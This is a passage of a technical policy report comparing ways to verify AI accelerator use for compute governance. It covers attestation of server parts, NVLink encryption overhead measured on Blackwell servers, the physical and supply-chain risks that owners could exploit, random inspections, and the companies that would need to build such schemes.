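| Limit clusters with attested switches | Switch firmware, routing software and cabling; controls on every route around the switches | Power supplies | Storage drives |
| Count a run's computation | Every accelerator in the run | CPU, network cards, switches, BMC; the rules must penalise missing records | Storage drives |
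| Identify training data that an auditor can inspect | Every accelerator in the run | CPU, storage drives, network cards, BMC | Cable layout |
| Check private data, or run tests that use outside tools | The accelerators; the CPU and its software | Network cards, storage drives, BMC | Cable layout |

Which column the BMC belongs in depends on the design. For licensing, it can stay out of the first column because a restart uses up part of the owner's licence. If the verifier took its inventory from the BMC's list, the scheme would have to trust the BMC. The last row also assumes that attestation would reveal any change the BMC made to the CPU's firmware.

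Honest owners may still care about parts that the verifier can ignore. A BMC supplier that could block licence renewals could shut down a customer's data centre, even though it could not help that customer cheat. The owner would have good reason to ask for attestation of the BMC, even if the scheme did not require it.

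## What encryption costs and what attestation costs

NVIDIA has used both encryption and attestation to protect the GPU fabric. In Hopper servers with eight accelerators, it attested the switches that carry traffic between accelerators but left the traffic unencrypted. In Blackwell servers, it encrypts that traffic. In Vera Rubin, the next generation, it extends encryption across a whole rack and still attests the switches.

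### Why NVIDIA changed its method

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its verification software explains that Hopper's copy engines would have to encrypt everything an accelerator sent over NVLink and decrypt it at the other end, which adds delay and slows some workloads. NVIDIA therefore created a mode called Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic between the CPU and the accelerators but trusts the data on NVLink without encrypting it. When NVIDIA released the mode, it gave performance as the reason for removing NVLink encryption, and it extended attestation to the server's four switches.

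In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a poster asked whether a physical attack could compromise the unencrypted traffic. The reply confirmed that it could and called the mode "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security" made to meet customer demand. It added that an attacker would need scarce equipment and would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might disturb the traffic enough for the user to notice. That may reassure a hospital that rents the server, but it is less reassuring in chip governance, because the user who would notice the disturbance is also the attacker.

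Blackwell removed much of the reason for the tradeoff. Its NVLink connections have dedicated hardware that encrypts and decrypts at close to full speed, according to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* The software took longer, and in August 2025 NVIDIA (2025) still supported only one Blackwell accelerator per confidential virtual machine. A user in the forum thread later reported eight B200s working with full NVLink encryption on a newer driver.

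The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack encrypts the links among its 72 accelerators, 36 CPUs and the NVLink fabric, according to VentureBeat. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that NVIDIA, in a briefing, credited the confidential computing features of the rack's new CPU with making this possible. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" at rack scale.

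Nertney and Gilson describe attesting dozens of accelerators, CPUs and switches in the rack as one trusted system. They probably include the switches because a switch with altered firmware could still drop or misdirect encrypted data.

### Paired runs on eight B200s

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures the performance overhead of Blackwell's encryption. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead, although they also published some very unfavourable results.

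The test used one server with eight B200s and Intel CPUs, and ran each workload twice on the same disks, models and accelerators. In one run, confidential mode was on and the software ran inside a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. In the other, both protections were off. The server was restarted between runs because traces of an earlier test could slow the next one. An early run without this precaution showed a 16% loss on a workload whose actual loss is 2%.

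| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one accelerator, patched software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four accelerators, patched software | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight accelerators, patched software | About 3% |
| Inference on one accelerator, unmodified software | 34 to 39% |
| Training on eight accelerators, 16-bit numbers | 10 to 13% |
| Training on eight accelerators, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

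Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. The figures for four and eight accelerators come from repeated tests with answers of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight accelerators was about 14%. The accelerators exchange a lot of data while they process the question and much less for each token of the answer, so a long answer spreads the initial loss over more tokens.

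Confidential mode did not slow the arithmetic itself or increase power use. It reserved 700 megabytes of each accelerator's memory, out of about 183 gigabytes.

### A cost per command and a cost per byte

The first source of the loss is the CPU's commands to the accelerator. Confidential mode encrypts the channel that carries them, using the session the driver sets up at the start. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. With eight accelerators in the protected group, each command took about 31 microseconds.

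A language model produces its answer in steps, and each step can require many commands. In one test on a single accelerator with vLLM, a popular program for running language models, the CPU sent about 185 commands per step:

extra time per step = 185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

Protection added a measured 2.28 milliseconds to a step that took 4.51 milliseconds without it. Output fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

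Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a sequence of commands once and launching the whole sequence with a single command. In a stripped-down test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long when the CPU sent the commands one by one, but only 4% longer when it launched them as a recording.

The 34 to 39% loss has a related cause. Normally the CPU copies the latest token out of the accelerator while the accelerator starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the copy delays the CPU's scheduling, so the accelerator sits idle between steps. A software patch moves the copying to a separate worker. With the patch and recorded commands, Asad and Grunseid measured losses close to zero on a similar one-accelerator workload, though with a different model.

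Encrypting the data that accelerators send to each other is the second source of loss. It reduced NVLink's bandwidth by 10 to 18%, and a very small message took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Software can't remove this loss, but developers can reduce it by dividing a model so that the accelerators exchange less data. In one inference test, using four accelerators instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the output.

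Training constantly exchanges large amounts of data, and Asad and Grunseid attribute all of its slowdown to encrypted communication. Lower bandwidth may not explain all of it. In one training run, each step grew from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. An 18% fall in bandwidth makes an exchange take 22% longer, so for lower bandwidth alone to add 1.85 seconds, exchanges would have had to take up about 8.4 seconds of the original step, which is possible but high. Slower small messages probably contributed, and the loss of some switch functions may have too.

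A governance scheme could probably avoid the overhead of encrypting each command, because the owner writes the commands and doesn't need to hide them from itself. A scheme that relies only on accelerators could leave this channel unencrypted and encrypt the fabric, unless the owner wanted the extra protection against thieves.

### How far the measurements agree

Results from other Blackwell tests vary widely. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that B300 accelerators in confidential mode did matrix arithmetic at 99.8% of their normal speed, but inference throughput fell by 13 to 27%. They attribute the loss to the connection between the CPU and the accelerator, which agrees with Asad and Grunseid's explanation for badly configured software. Tinfoil (2026), another confidential computing vendor, found that delays between tokens increased by 1% to over 100%.

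NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance in confidential mode, but its results for one model on B300s show throughput losses between 1.0% and 7.5%, averaging 3.9%. NVIDIA ran the unprotected baseline without an option called symmetric memory. Elsewhere, it credits a technique of that name with up to 2.5 times the performance for small and medium-sized messages on eight-accelerator servers. If confidential mode can't use the option, a comparison with the fastest ordinary setup would show a larger loss.

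For inference, the differences seem to come mostly from software and should shrink as developers adopt the patches. An earlier study, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), found an average performance loss below 9% on single accelerators, which have no fabric to encrypt.

The performance loss in training is less settled, and it matters more to most governance proposals. Tinfoil found a loss of 18 to 32%, while Asad and Grunseid found 10 to 13%. The two teams used different training software, which may explain some of the gap. For now, the range for one server is roughly 10 to 30%.

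Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase becomes a significant burden for developers at 1 to 2% in typical conditions, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% with high-level support. Well-configured inference stays within the 5% threshold, but training exceeds it even on the lower figures. A developer with 100,000 accelerators who lost 12% of training throughput would lose the work of 12,000 accelerators. Those would cost $360 million at the $30,000 that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100.

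### An estimate from before the measurements

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated how much of an H100's computing power encryption would take. They assumed 256-bit AES-GCM, which mixes the data in 14 rounds of about four operations each. They rounded this to 50 operations per byte and added half as many again for authentication, for a total of 75. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple 8-bit operations per second, and its NVLink connections carry 900 gigabytes per second, so:

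share of computing power = (900 × 10⁹ × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

| What the accelerator encrypts | Gigabytes per second | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe traffic | 128 | 0.5% |
| NVLink traffic | 900 | 3% |
| High-bandwidth memory traffic | 3,000 | 11% |

(Their published PCIe calculation repeats the memory's figure of 3,000 by mistake, but 128 gives their answer of 0.5%.)

Petrie and Aarne's 3% estimate for NVLink happens to match the loss in well-configured inference, but the two numbers measure different things. The estimate counts the arithmetic that encryption requires. Blackwell does that arithmetic in separate circuits, so its computing speed barely changes, and the inference loss comes from slower links and waiting. The estimate is better read as a rough guide to the extra circuitry and energy that encryption needs. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published how much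 chip area its encryption hardware takes.

The arithmetic alone can be misleading, because PCIe has the lowest estimate but its connection between CPU and accelerator caused the largest measured losses. One reason is that the CPU's side of the encryption runs in software, on about one processor core per accelerator. Asad and Grunseid found that this limited large transfers to roughly 10 gigabytes per second, and that using more threads didn't help.

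The memory estimate has not been tested on high-bandwidth memory, which sits inside the chip package and which NVIDIA leaves unencrypted. But NVIDIA does encrypt memory traffic on the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell accelerator whose memory sits outside the chip. So encrypting an accelerator's memory is feasible, at least at that product's speeds.

For hardware that can't encrypt all traffic, Petrie and Aarne also suggest the less demanding option of authenticating a random sample. That might be enough to verify claims about workloads, since the verifier mainly needs to know where data came from. It wouldn't enforce a limit on cluster size, because an accelerator outside the approved group could still read the data.

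### Traffic between servers

Asad and Grunseid tested a single server, but the largest training runs use thousands. Normally, a network card reads an accelerator's memory directly through a feature called GPUDirect RDMA. Confidential mode blocks that feature, so the data has to travel from the accelerator to its CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the receiving accelerator.

This route uses the slow encrypted link between CPU and accelerator twice. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, that link carried 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second, compared with about 52 without protection. Moving ten gigabytes out of one accelerator would take one to three seconds instead of a fifth of a second. With the present system, training across many servers would probably slow down more than training within one, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure this.

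The industry plans to solve this with the newer PCIe encryption method, TDISP, which would admit the network card to the protected environment and restore direct transfers. But it would add the card to the trusted computing base, so an accelerator-only scheme would still need its own encryption. Petrie and Aarne note that some network cards already encrypt up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, so hardware can encrypt at a useful speed. Nertney and Gilson refer to a multi-server version of confidential computing for Vera Rubin, which may eventually provide measurements.

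### Switches that add and copy data

A switch can speed up training by adding together the accelerators' partial results, but this conflicts with end-to-end encryption. Suppose eight accelerators each hold one gigabyte of partial results, and each needs the total. If the switch does the addition, each accelerator sends and receives one gigabyte. If the accelerators do it themselves by passing pieces around a ring, each sends and receives 1.75 gigabytes, and the figure approaches two in larger groups.

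With AES-GCM, the sum of two encrypted values doesn't decrypt to the sum of the originals, so the designer must either give up the speed-up from adding values in the switch or trust the switch to decrypt the data. A designer who trusts the switch must attest it after all.

Switches can also multicast, or send copies of one message to many accelerators. The designer faces the same choice here with today's products, because Blackwell's confidential mode blocks multicast, according to Asad and Grunseid. They adapted one operation to work without multicast but did not measure the resulting overhead separately.

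In principle, though, a switch could copy encrypted data without reading it if every receiver had the sender's key. Petrie and Aarne's protocol for encrypted clusters would allow this, because it gives each sender one key for all its receivers. Encryption can't be the only reason for NVIDIA's restriction, because Hopper's Protected PCIe mode also lacks the multicast functions, even though its fabric is unencrypted. A future design might recover multicast, but addition would still require a trusted switch.

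Confidential mode also disables precise timers and the profilers developers use to find slow code, because both could leak protected information. NVIDIA considers the loss of profilers an inherent limit of confidential computing. A separate mode makes the profilers available, but an accelerator in that mode fails attestation. A governance scheme that required continuous attestation would have to make an exception for debugging or find a safe way to provide the same information.

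Operators lose some flexibility too. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for running confidential workloads in containers require every accelerator on a server to use confidential mode. A virtual machine that needs several accelerators must take all of the server's accelerators.

### What attestation costs

Attestation takes very little computing time. NVIDIA says it typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to later requests. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the start-up delay. A governance verifier would want to repeat the check, and NVIDIA recommends regular attestation. But signing a short report every day or week would have almost no effect on training.

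To support attestation, the manufacturer pays once for each part's root of trust, key and certificate, plus the initial design work. New spending would go mainly to the small logic chips and other parts that can't yet attest, and there appears to be no public price for adding identity hardware to them.

Encryption still requires some attestation. Before an accelerator shares a key, it has to verify that the other end is a genuine accelerator with approved firmware. Both approaches therefore attest the accelerators, but the approach without encryption must also attest all the other server components.

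Reference values need constant maintenance. NVIDIA's release notes for one version of its GB200 rack software list separate versions for the accelerators, network cards, programmable logic and external roots of trust. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the combinations of accelerator firmware and driver that the company supports in each confidential mode, along with the status of the reference values.

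If a server model has 20 kinds of component and each receives three firmware updates a year, the verifier must obtain and approve 60 new reference values a year for that model. A scheme that relies only on the accelerator would require three. The total workload depends on how many server models are in use, and each model takes about the same effort whether there are a thousand servers or a million. Each update costs more if the verifier wants an outside laboratory to review the new version.

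The longer the verifier takes to approve a security fix, the more time it has to look for a backdoor, but until it approves the fix, honest owners have to choose between running flawed firmware and failing the check. Owners may also be unable to reverse a bad update. According to the matrix, Hopper servers with firmware 1.8.0 or later can't return to version 1.7.1 or earlier.

### False alarms

Each additional check is another chance to accuse an honest owner. Suppose a server has 20 components, and each wrongly fails its check 0.1% of the time. If the failures are independent, then:

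chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

In a fleet of 10,000 servers, every round of checks would flag about 200. Investigating them would take about 400 hours at two hours each. A scheme that checked only the eight accelerators in each server would flag about 80.

Repeating a failed check would clear most false alarms that happen by chance. If the second failure were independent of the first, the same component would fail twice in only about one server in 50,000. But many false alarms have a lasting cause. A mistake in the reference value for a piece of firmware would flag every server that used it, however often the verifier repeated the check.

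Faults can also look like evasion. NVIDIA reported that Hopper server firmware 1.6.0 increased the risk that an accelerator or switch would disappear from the PCIe connection after a power cycle. A restart brought it back, and version 1.7.0 fixed the problem. Until then, a verifier that treated every missing part as a violation would have wrongly accused some owners.

No public source appears to give a false alarm rate for attestation across a large fleet. The nearest evidence is a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, and the research firm IDC. VentureBeat reports that 84% of respondents had trouble validating attestations, but that figure covers all kinds of difficulty and doesn't measure how often a check fails.

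### Which costs recur

| Cost | When someone pays it | Public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption circuits | Once per chip | Only Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate |
| Adapting software to encryption | Once per program, plus upkeep | None apparent |
| Slower work within a server | All the time | About 1 to 3% for well-configured inference; 10 to 13% or more for training |
| Slower work between servers | All the time | Not measured by Asad and Grunseid |
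| Identity hardware and certificates | Once per part, plus upkeep of the certificate service | None apparent |
| Reference values | At every firmware update | None apparent |
| False alarms | At every round of checks | None apparent |

We can't make a proper comparison without the missing figures, but an invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose an operator owns 10,000 servers, each with eight accelerators that cost $30,000 apiece and last five years. The accelerators cost $480 million a year. Losing 3% of their output to encryption wastes about $14 million a year, and losing 12% wastes about $58 million. If attestation requires 50 people to maintain reference values and investigate alarms, at $300,000 each per year, it costs $15 million a year in staff.

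On these numbers, the two methods cost about the same for inference, and attestation is much cheaper for training. With ten times as many servers, the losses from encryption would grow tenfold. Attestation would produce ten times as many alarms, but the work on reference values would hardly change, so the financial case for attestation gets stronger as the fleet grows.

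## What risk each choice leaves

Whichever approach a scheme chooses, the owner has time, money and physical possession of the hardware. The commercial products a scheme would probably build on have written limits on what they protect against, and those limits exclude much of what this owner could do.

### What the vendors promise

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks but covers basic ones, including the use of a device that reads the connection between a CPU and its memory. Protection against such a device depends on the CPU makers, Intel and AMD, and neither offers it in full.

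An AMD white paper, AMD (2020), describes the limits of the technology that isolates virtual machines on its CPUs. AMD assumes that every PCI device and nearly all the other software on the server may be malicious. The design also resists someone who removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere, but it does not cover someone who interferes with the memory connection while the machine runs. AMD called such attacks "very complex" and said they required a lot of access and resources.

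Intel (2026) sets similar limits. It promises only partial secrecy for memory contents under physical attack. Its stronger mode partly protects the contents from being changed, and its standard mode gives no such protection. Neither mode stops an attacker from restoring an older copy.

According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed in October 2025 that an attacker with physical access to a server's CPU memory and equipment costing under $1,000 could undermine the attestation of current Intel and AMD CPUs. The attacker could then undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation through the CPU's.

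The CPU makers did not change their position. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel keeps such attacks out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announces no plans for a fix and cites the 2020 white paper. Intel kept the same limits when it revised its paper the following April.

The security expert Schneier (2025) objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these products are supposed to address. Cloud customers can reasonably disagree, because they can choose a provider with good guards and a reputation to protect.

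A regulator can't choose the owner, and the owner may gain a lot by cheating. Eight accelerators at $30,000 each cost $240,000, so the equipment needed to cheat would add less than 0.5% to the price of one server, and the owner could reuse it on others. Ansari quotes a similar warning from RAND that accelerators' existing security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

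### Dependencies that a list of parts can miss

The researchers explained that a weakness in CPUs affected GPUs because NVIDIA's confidential mode uses the CPU's isolated virtual machine as its trust anchor. The verifier accepts a report about the GPU because software in that virtual machine checked it, and accepts the software because the CPU signed a measurement of it. It accepts the signature because only a genuine CPU should have the signing key, but in this case keeping the key secret depended on the secrecy of memory outside the CPU.

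A scheme's designers could list the CPU as a trusted part without noticing that they also rely on the memory modules beside it. A better way to find such dependencies would be to trace each key to every place where it, or data that reveals it, might be exposed.

An accelerator-only scheme would avoid this failure if the accelerator communicated directly with the verifier. Location checks, licences counted in clock cycles and encrypted cluster limits would not use the CPU's signature, so a stolen CPU key would be useless against them. But the scheme would still be exposed to flaws in the accelerator and to physical attacks on it, including attacks on its unencrypted high-bandwidth memory. It would also need a trusted CPU for some tasks, such as checking private training data.

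Reaching memory inside an accelerator package should cost far more than reaching a module on a motherboard, but how much more is uncertain, and the cost may fall. AMD's white paper described attacks on a running memory connection as very complex, and less than six years later researchers carried one out with under $1,000 of equipment.

A scheme that attests every component is the most exposed, because it relies on the CPU to attest the driver and other software. The verifier could revoke a stolen CPU key, but only after learning of the theft. A sealed enclosure helps if it surrounds the CPU and its memory as well as the accelerators. If it surrounds only the accelerators, the guarantee processor must not rely on anything the CPU reports.

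### How far one failure spreads

All accelerators of a given model share the same root-of-trust design, so a flaw in one usually affects them all. Some of these flaws are permanent. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers often burn the first start-up code into the chip, where it cannot be updated, and that researchers have found unfixable flaws of this kind in Apple's products. A scheme that trusts only the accelerator has no other component to fall back on if such a flaw is found.

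The damage depends on whether the owner must repeat the attack on every chip. The threat model in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* includes a secret project with a $1 billion budget. If the project spent all of it on defeating 10,000 chips, it could afford $100,000 per chip, more than three times the price of an H100. An attack that needs weeks of laboratory work on each chip might still be too slow. If the project could exploit a flaw through software, or extract one secret that worked on every chip, the cost per chip would be close to zero.

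*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* tries to make attacks expensive to repeat, even within one chip. Its 10,000 security blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Even with a 99.9% chance of success on each block, the chance of disabling 5,000 in a row would be:

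0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

This calculation assumes each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A mistake in the shared design could defeat all 10,000 blocks at once, so the proposal mixes several designs, including one that uses no cryptography. Its main design stores only public keys, which leaves no secret to steal. That works for licensing, where the chip only has to check someone else's signature. Location checks and workload claims require the chip to sign messages, so for those tasks it must protect a secret key. Ansari also doubts that the planned 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against physical attacks.

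A scheme that relies on many parts is more likely to have flaws, but manufacturers can often fix them. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw that could let someone with administrator access, such as an owner, interfere with a protected virtual machine. AMD has released or planned fixes.

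A fix also depends on the vendor choosing to provide one. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that takes physical access to exploit. AMD considered it outside the threat model but still issued firmware fixes in December 2025. AMD planned no fix for another physical attack, described in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. A governance scheme would need vendors to commit in advance to fixing flaws that ordinary customers might accept.

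If an owner has already copied a signing key, a firmware update won't fix the problem, and the verifier must revoke the key and have the part issued with a new one. A flaw in a widely used BMC can also affect as many servers as a flaw in an accelerator. Relying on many attested parts makes failures easier to repair, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of machines each failure affects.

With sealed enclosures, a physical breach exposes only the accelerators inside the breached enclosure. To obtain 10,000 accelerators, the $1 billion project would have to open 139 racks of 72 and could spend about $7.2 million on each rack. A rack enclosure that costs $1 million to defeat would therefore not stop the project, although it would deter a company hoping to save a smaller sum. If each accelerator had its own enclosure, the project would have to defeat 10,000 enclosures and could spend $100,000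 on each.

Ansari points out that putting enforcement in a single guarantee processor inside each enclosure makes it easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. A flaw in the processor's design could affect every enclosure at once, without anyone opening them. Replacing the flawed processors would mean opening every enclosure under supervision.

### Who holds the signing keys

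All three approaches depend on whoever approves firmware and certifies that parts are genuine. NVIDIA does both for its own accelerators, and Gu and colleagues describe its confidential computing system as proprietary and hard to inspect.

If someone stole NVIDIA's firmware key, or a government forced the company to use it, altered firmware could pass secure boot. A verifier with its own list of approved measurements might still catch this, because the altered firmware's measurement would not be on the list. Misuse of the key that certifies chip identities would be more dangerous, because someone could make an ordinary computer pass as a genuine accelerator. A register of every chip's public key, compiled at the factory, would expose the fake because its key would be missing.

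Attesting more components adds signing authorities, any of which could vouch for a bad part. A guarantee processor also needs a signing authority, but its designers can choose one that both sides accept.

Baker and colleagues note that a verifier taking over firmware approval would also have to revoke the hardware designer's signing keys. The verifier and the owner could produce reference values together by simulating a correct start-up in a protected environment, so neither would have to accept the designer's.

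For licensing, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends several signers and different keys for different batches of chips. Batches would have to be small, because one stolen key for a batch of 10,000 would unlock enough chips for the $1 billion project. Losing a key could disable every chip that depends on it, so the paper also recommends keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions.

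### Hardware altered before delivery

An owner that is a state, or has a state's help, may be able to alter chips before they leave the factory. One change to the design could affect an entire production run, as Ansari warns. Attestation may not reveal the change, because a chip with an altered root of trust can sign a report that shows nothing wrong.

NVIDIA says hardware vendors give customers ways to detect changes made during shipping. Those methods protect an honest buyer from a dishonest shipper, but in chip governance the buyer may have arranged the change.

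Outside examiners therefore have to look at the hardware itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that international inspectors review the design and check that a few randomly chosen chips match it. Baker and colleagues describe how a laboratory could do this by removing a chip's layers one at a time and scanning each with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so to save time the laboratory could expose a different layer in each of many copies of the chip, or scan only the security circuits.

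Examining many copies of a chip works well if every copy contains the same alteration. If only a few do, the laboratory might expose the wrong layer of an altered chip and miss the change. The examiners must also understand what they see, because comparing a chip with its published design won't reveal a backdoor that is part of the design. Baker and colleagues also warn that an open, trustworthy root of trust could be a decoy that doesn't control the rest of the chip.

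An accelerator-only scheme requires examiners to study one very complicated chip, and a scheme that attests every component requires them to study dozens of other components as well. A guarantee processor is much easier to examine, and its interlock could limit the harm an altered accelerator does, provided the processor still gets a reliable count of the accelerator's operations.

### Power, clocks and firmware storage

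An accelerator draws power from the board and may also depend on it for timing signals and the memory that stores its firmware. Signatures and version checks can protect the firmware, but not the power or timing, which carry no messages to sign. An owner who controls the power and timing may be able to make a security check malfunction.

Chip designers can add sensors that stop the chip when they detect abnormal conditions, or repeat important checks in separate circuits so that one error isn't enough to defeat them. Attesting the board's power controllers would help only where those controllers have a root of trust, and many apparently don't. An enclosure around the regulators and clocks would make it harder for an owner to disturb individual circuits, though the owner could still cut the outside power.

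### What inspections add

Inspectors can find tampering that no remote check reveals, and they don't have to examine every chip. If an owner has tampered with 1% of a large fleet, a randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being clean. If inspection always detects tampering, then:

chance that 300 checks find at least one tampered chip = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of chips the owner has tampered with and how often inspectors recognise the tampering. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000.

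| Share tampered with | Checks for a 95% chance, if inspection always detects tampering | Checks if inspection detects it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

If an owner has a 5% chance of escaping detection in one inspection, a second inspection cuts the chance of escaping both to about 0.25%, provided the tampered chips stay in the fleet and inspectors draw a fresh sample each time.

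*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets the sample size at the number of checks needed to catch at least one chip from each large training run. For a run on 10,000 chips in a fleet of a million, that is again about 300. Inspectors could check the chips' serial numbers and look for damage to their security features, either at the data centre or at a neutral site. Most physical attacks on a chip would leave damage that is almost impossible to hide, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging.

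*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends random inspections at short notice, so that owners can't prepare, and suggests video surveillance of data centres, warehouses and shipments. For export controls, IAPS proposes that the regulator require owners to quickly send in particular chips, identified by serial number. The regulator could lend them replacements from a reserve stock. A late or damaged chip would lead to an investigation, and the programme could start where smuggling is most likely, such as in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

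Inspections help most against attacks that the owner must repeat on each machine. An owner who attacked 10,000 chips this way would leave thousands of pieces of evidence for inspectors to find. Inspections help much less when one attack is enough. If an owner opened a single server among 100,000 and copied a key that let other machines pass attestation, inspectors would need to check 95,000 servers for a 95% chance of checking that one. Even then, they might miss the attack if the owner had removed the equipment and left no visible damage.

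A scheme should therefore avoid secrets that work on more than one machine, and the verifier should look for the same identity appearing in two places. Inspectors also need to check every component the scheme relies on. If they examine only accelerators, they will miss tampering with a CPU's memory. An enclosure makes this easier because they can check the outside of a rack instead of 72 separate chips.

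Finding hidden changes made at the factory costs much more because the laboratory destroys the chips it examines. Three hundred accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $9 million, before laboratory fees. A random sample also cannot include a chip that is missing from the register, so the sample has to come from factory records rather than the owner's list.

| Choice | Risk that remains | What reduces it |
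|---|---|---|
| Trust only the accelerator | A permanent flaw in the root of trust affects every unit | Outside review before manufacture; several independent security designs on each chip |
| Trust only the accelerator | The owner opens the package or extracts its key | Tamper-evident packaging; random inspections; a different key for every chip |
| Trust only the accelerator | Abnormal power or timing disrupts a check | Sensors and repeated checks inside the package |
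| Attest every component | Physical access to CPU memory undermines the CPU's reports | Direct sessions between accelerator and verifier; physical protection for the CPU and its memory |
| Attest every component | Approved firmware contains a flaw | A vendor commitment to issue fixes; a minimum firmware version; new keys after a theft |
| Attest every component | Some parts can't prove what they run | A nearby root of trust that measures them; a design that makes them harmless |
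| Use a sealed enclosure | One breach exposes everything inside | Smaller enclosures; tamper response; random inspections |
| Use a sealed enclosure | A flaw in the guarantee processor affects every unit | An open design; processors from several makers; supervised replacement |
| All three | Someone steals or misuses a signing key | Several required signers; small key batches; reference values that the verifier controls |
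| All three | Someone alters hardware before delivery | Design review; laboratory examination of random samples |
| All three | Chips are missing from the register | Records that begin at the factory; penalties for missing chips |

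## Who would have to build it and what they stand to gain or lose

An accelerator-only scheme needs a few chip designers to cooperate. Full attestation also needs the companies that make, assemble and operate the rest of the server. An outside developer could supply a sealed enclosure, but would still need help from the chip designers. Few proposals name the companies involved, so the table lists companies inferred from the designs and from the suppliers of NVIDIA's servers.

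| Who | Trust only the accelerator | Attest every component | Use a sealed enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator designers, such as NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon | Build the checks, protected storage and encrypted links into the chip | Publish reference values for every firmware version | Give the guarantee processor access to the data path |
| CPU makers, such as Intel and AMD | Nothing for most tasks | Attest the software that controls the accelerators | Little, if the enclosure surrounds the CPU |
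| Makers of BMCs, switches, retimers and logic chips | Nothing | Add identity keys and publish reference values | Little |
| Server assemblers | Nothing | Record which part went into which server | Fit the enclosure and its cooling |
| Cloud operators | Pass on licences and location checks | Keep firmware on approved versions and report repairs | Let inspectors supervise repairs |
| Outside developers | Review the chip's design | Review firmware | Design the enclosure and the guarantee processor |

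The more companies a scheme depends on, the more likely it is to be delayed. If each of the nine companies that supply firmware for the DGX B200 had a 95% chance of meeting a regulator's deadline, independently of the others, the chance that all nine would meet it would be only 63%. NVIDIA could improve that chance because it chooses the suppliers and can require attestation in their contracts.

Google and Amazon own many of the servers that use their accelerators. In those servers, the company that signs the firmware is also the owner being checked, so a verifier would have to approve the firmware rather than rely on the company's signature.

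### What customers already pay for

Some of the work is happening for commercial reasons. Nertney and Gilson explain that NVIDIA developed its attestation system for confidential computing on Hopper accelerators. It is now extending the system to fleet monitoring and to "out-of-band" attestation, which bypasses the server's main operating system.

IFP, a Washington think tank, sees wider demand for hardware that can verify claims about AI. Developers want to show that a model passed a safety test without handing over the model, and customers want to know that they are getting the model they pay for. IFP compares this to the used-car market before odometers, when buyers couldn't tell how far a car had travelled and were reluctant to buy.

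IFP doesn't expect companies to build this hardware on their own, at least not in time for the data centres of the next few years. It argues that none of them has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives. It proposes an open three-year research programme to develop a guarantee processor and an anti-tamper enclosure, costing about $30 million, the price of 1,000 accelerators at $30,000 each. The programme would produce a prototype tested in realistic conditions, which industry would then have to turn into a product.

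Customers probably won't pay for everything a governance scheme needs. A hospital will pay to keep a cloud company's staff away from its records, and that money supports work on attestation and encryption. An AI company has little reason to pay for a licence check that it can't switch off, but it might pay for a tamper-resistant enclosure to guard against theft.

### Where an outsider could fit in

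An outside developer has to work with the servers that chip designers sell. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) examine NVIDIA's latest rack in *Vera Rubin*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They expect most of the largest cloud companies to replace the BlueField-4 network card in each compute tray with a card of their choice. A guarantee processor could go in that position without any change to the accelerator.

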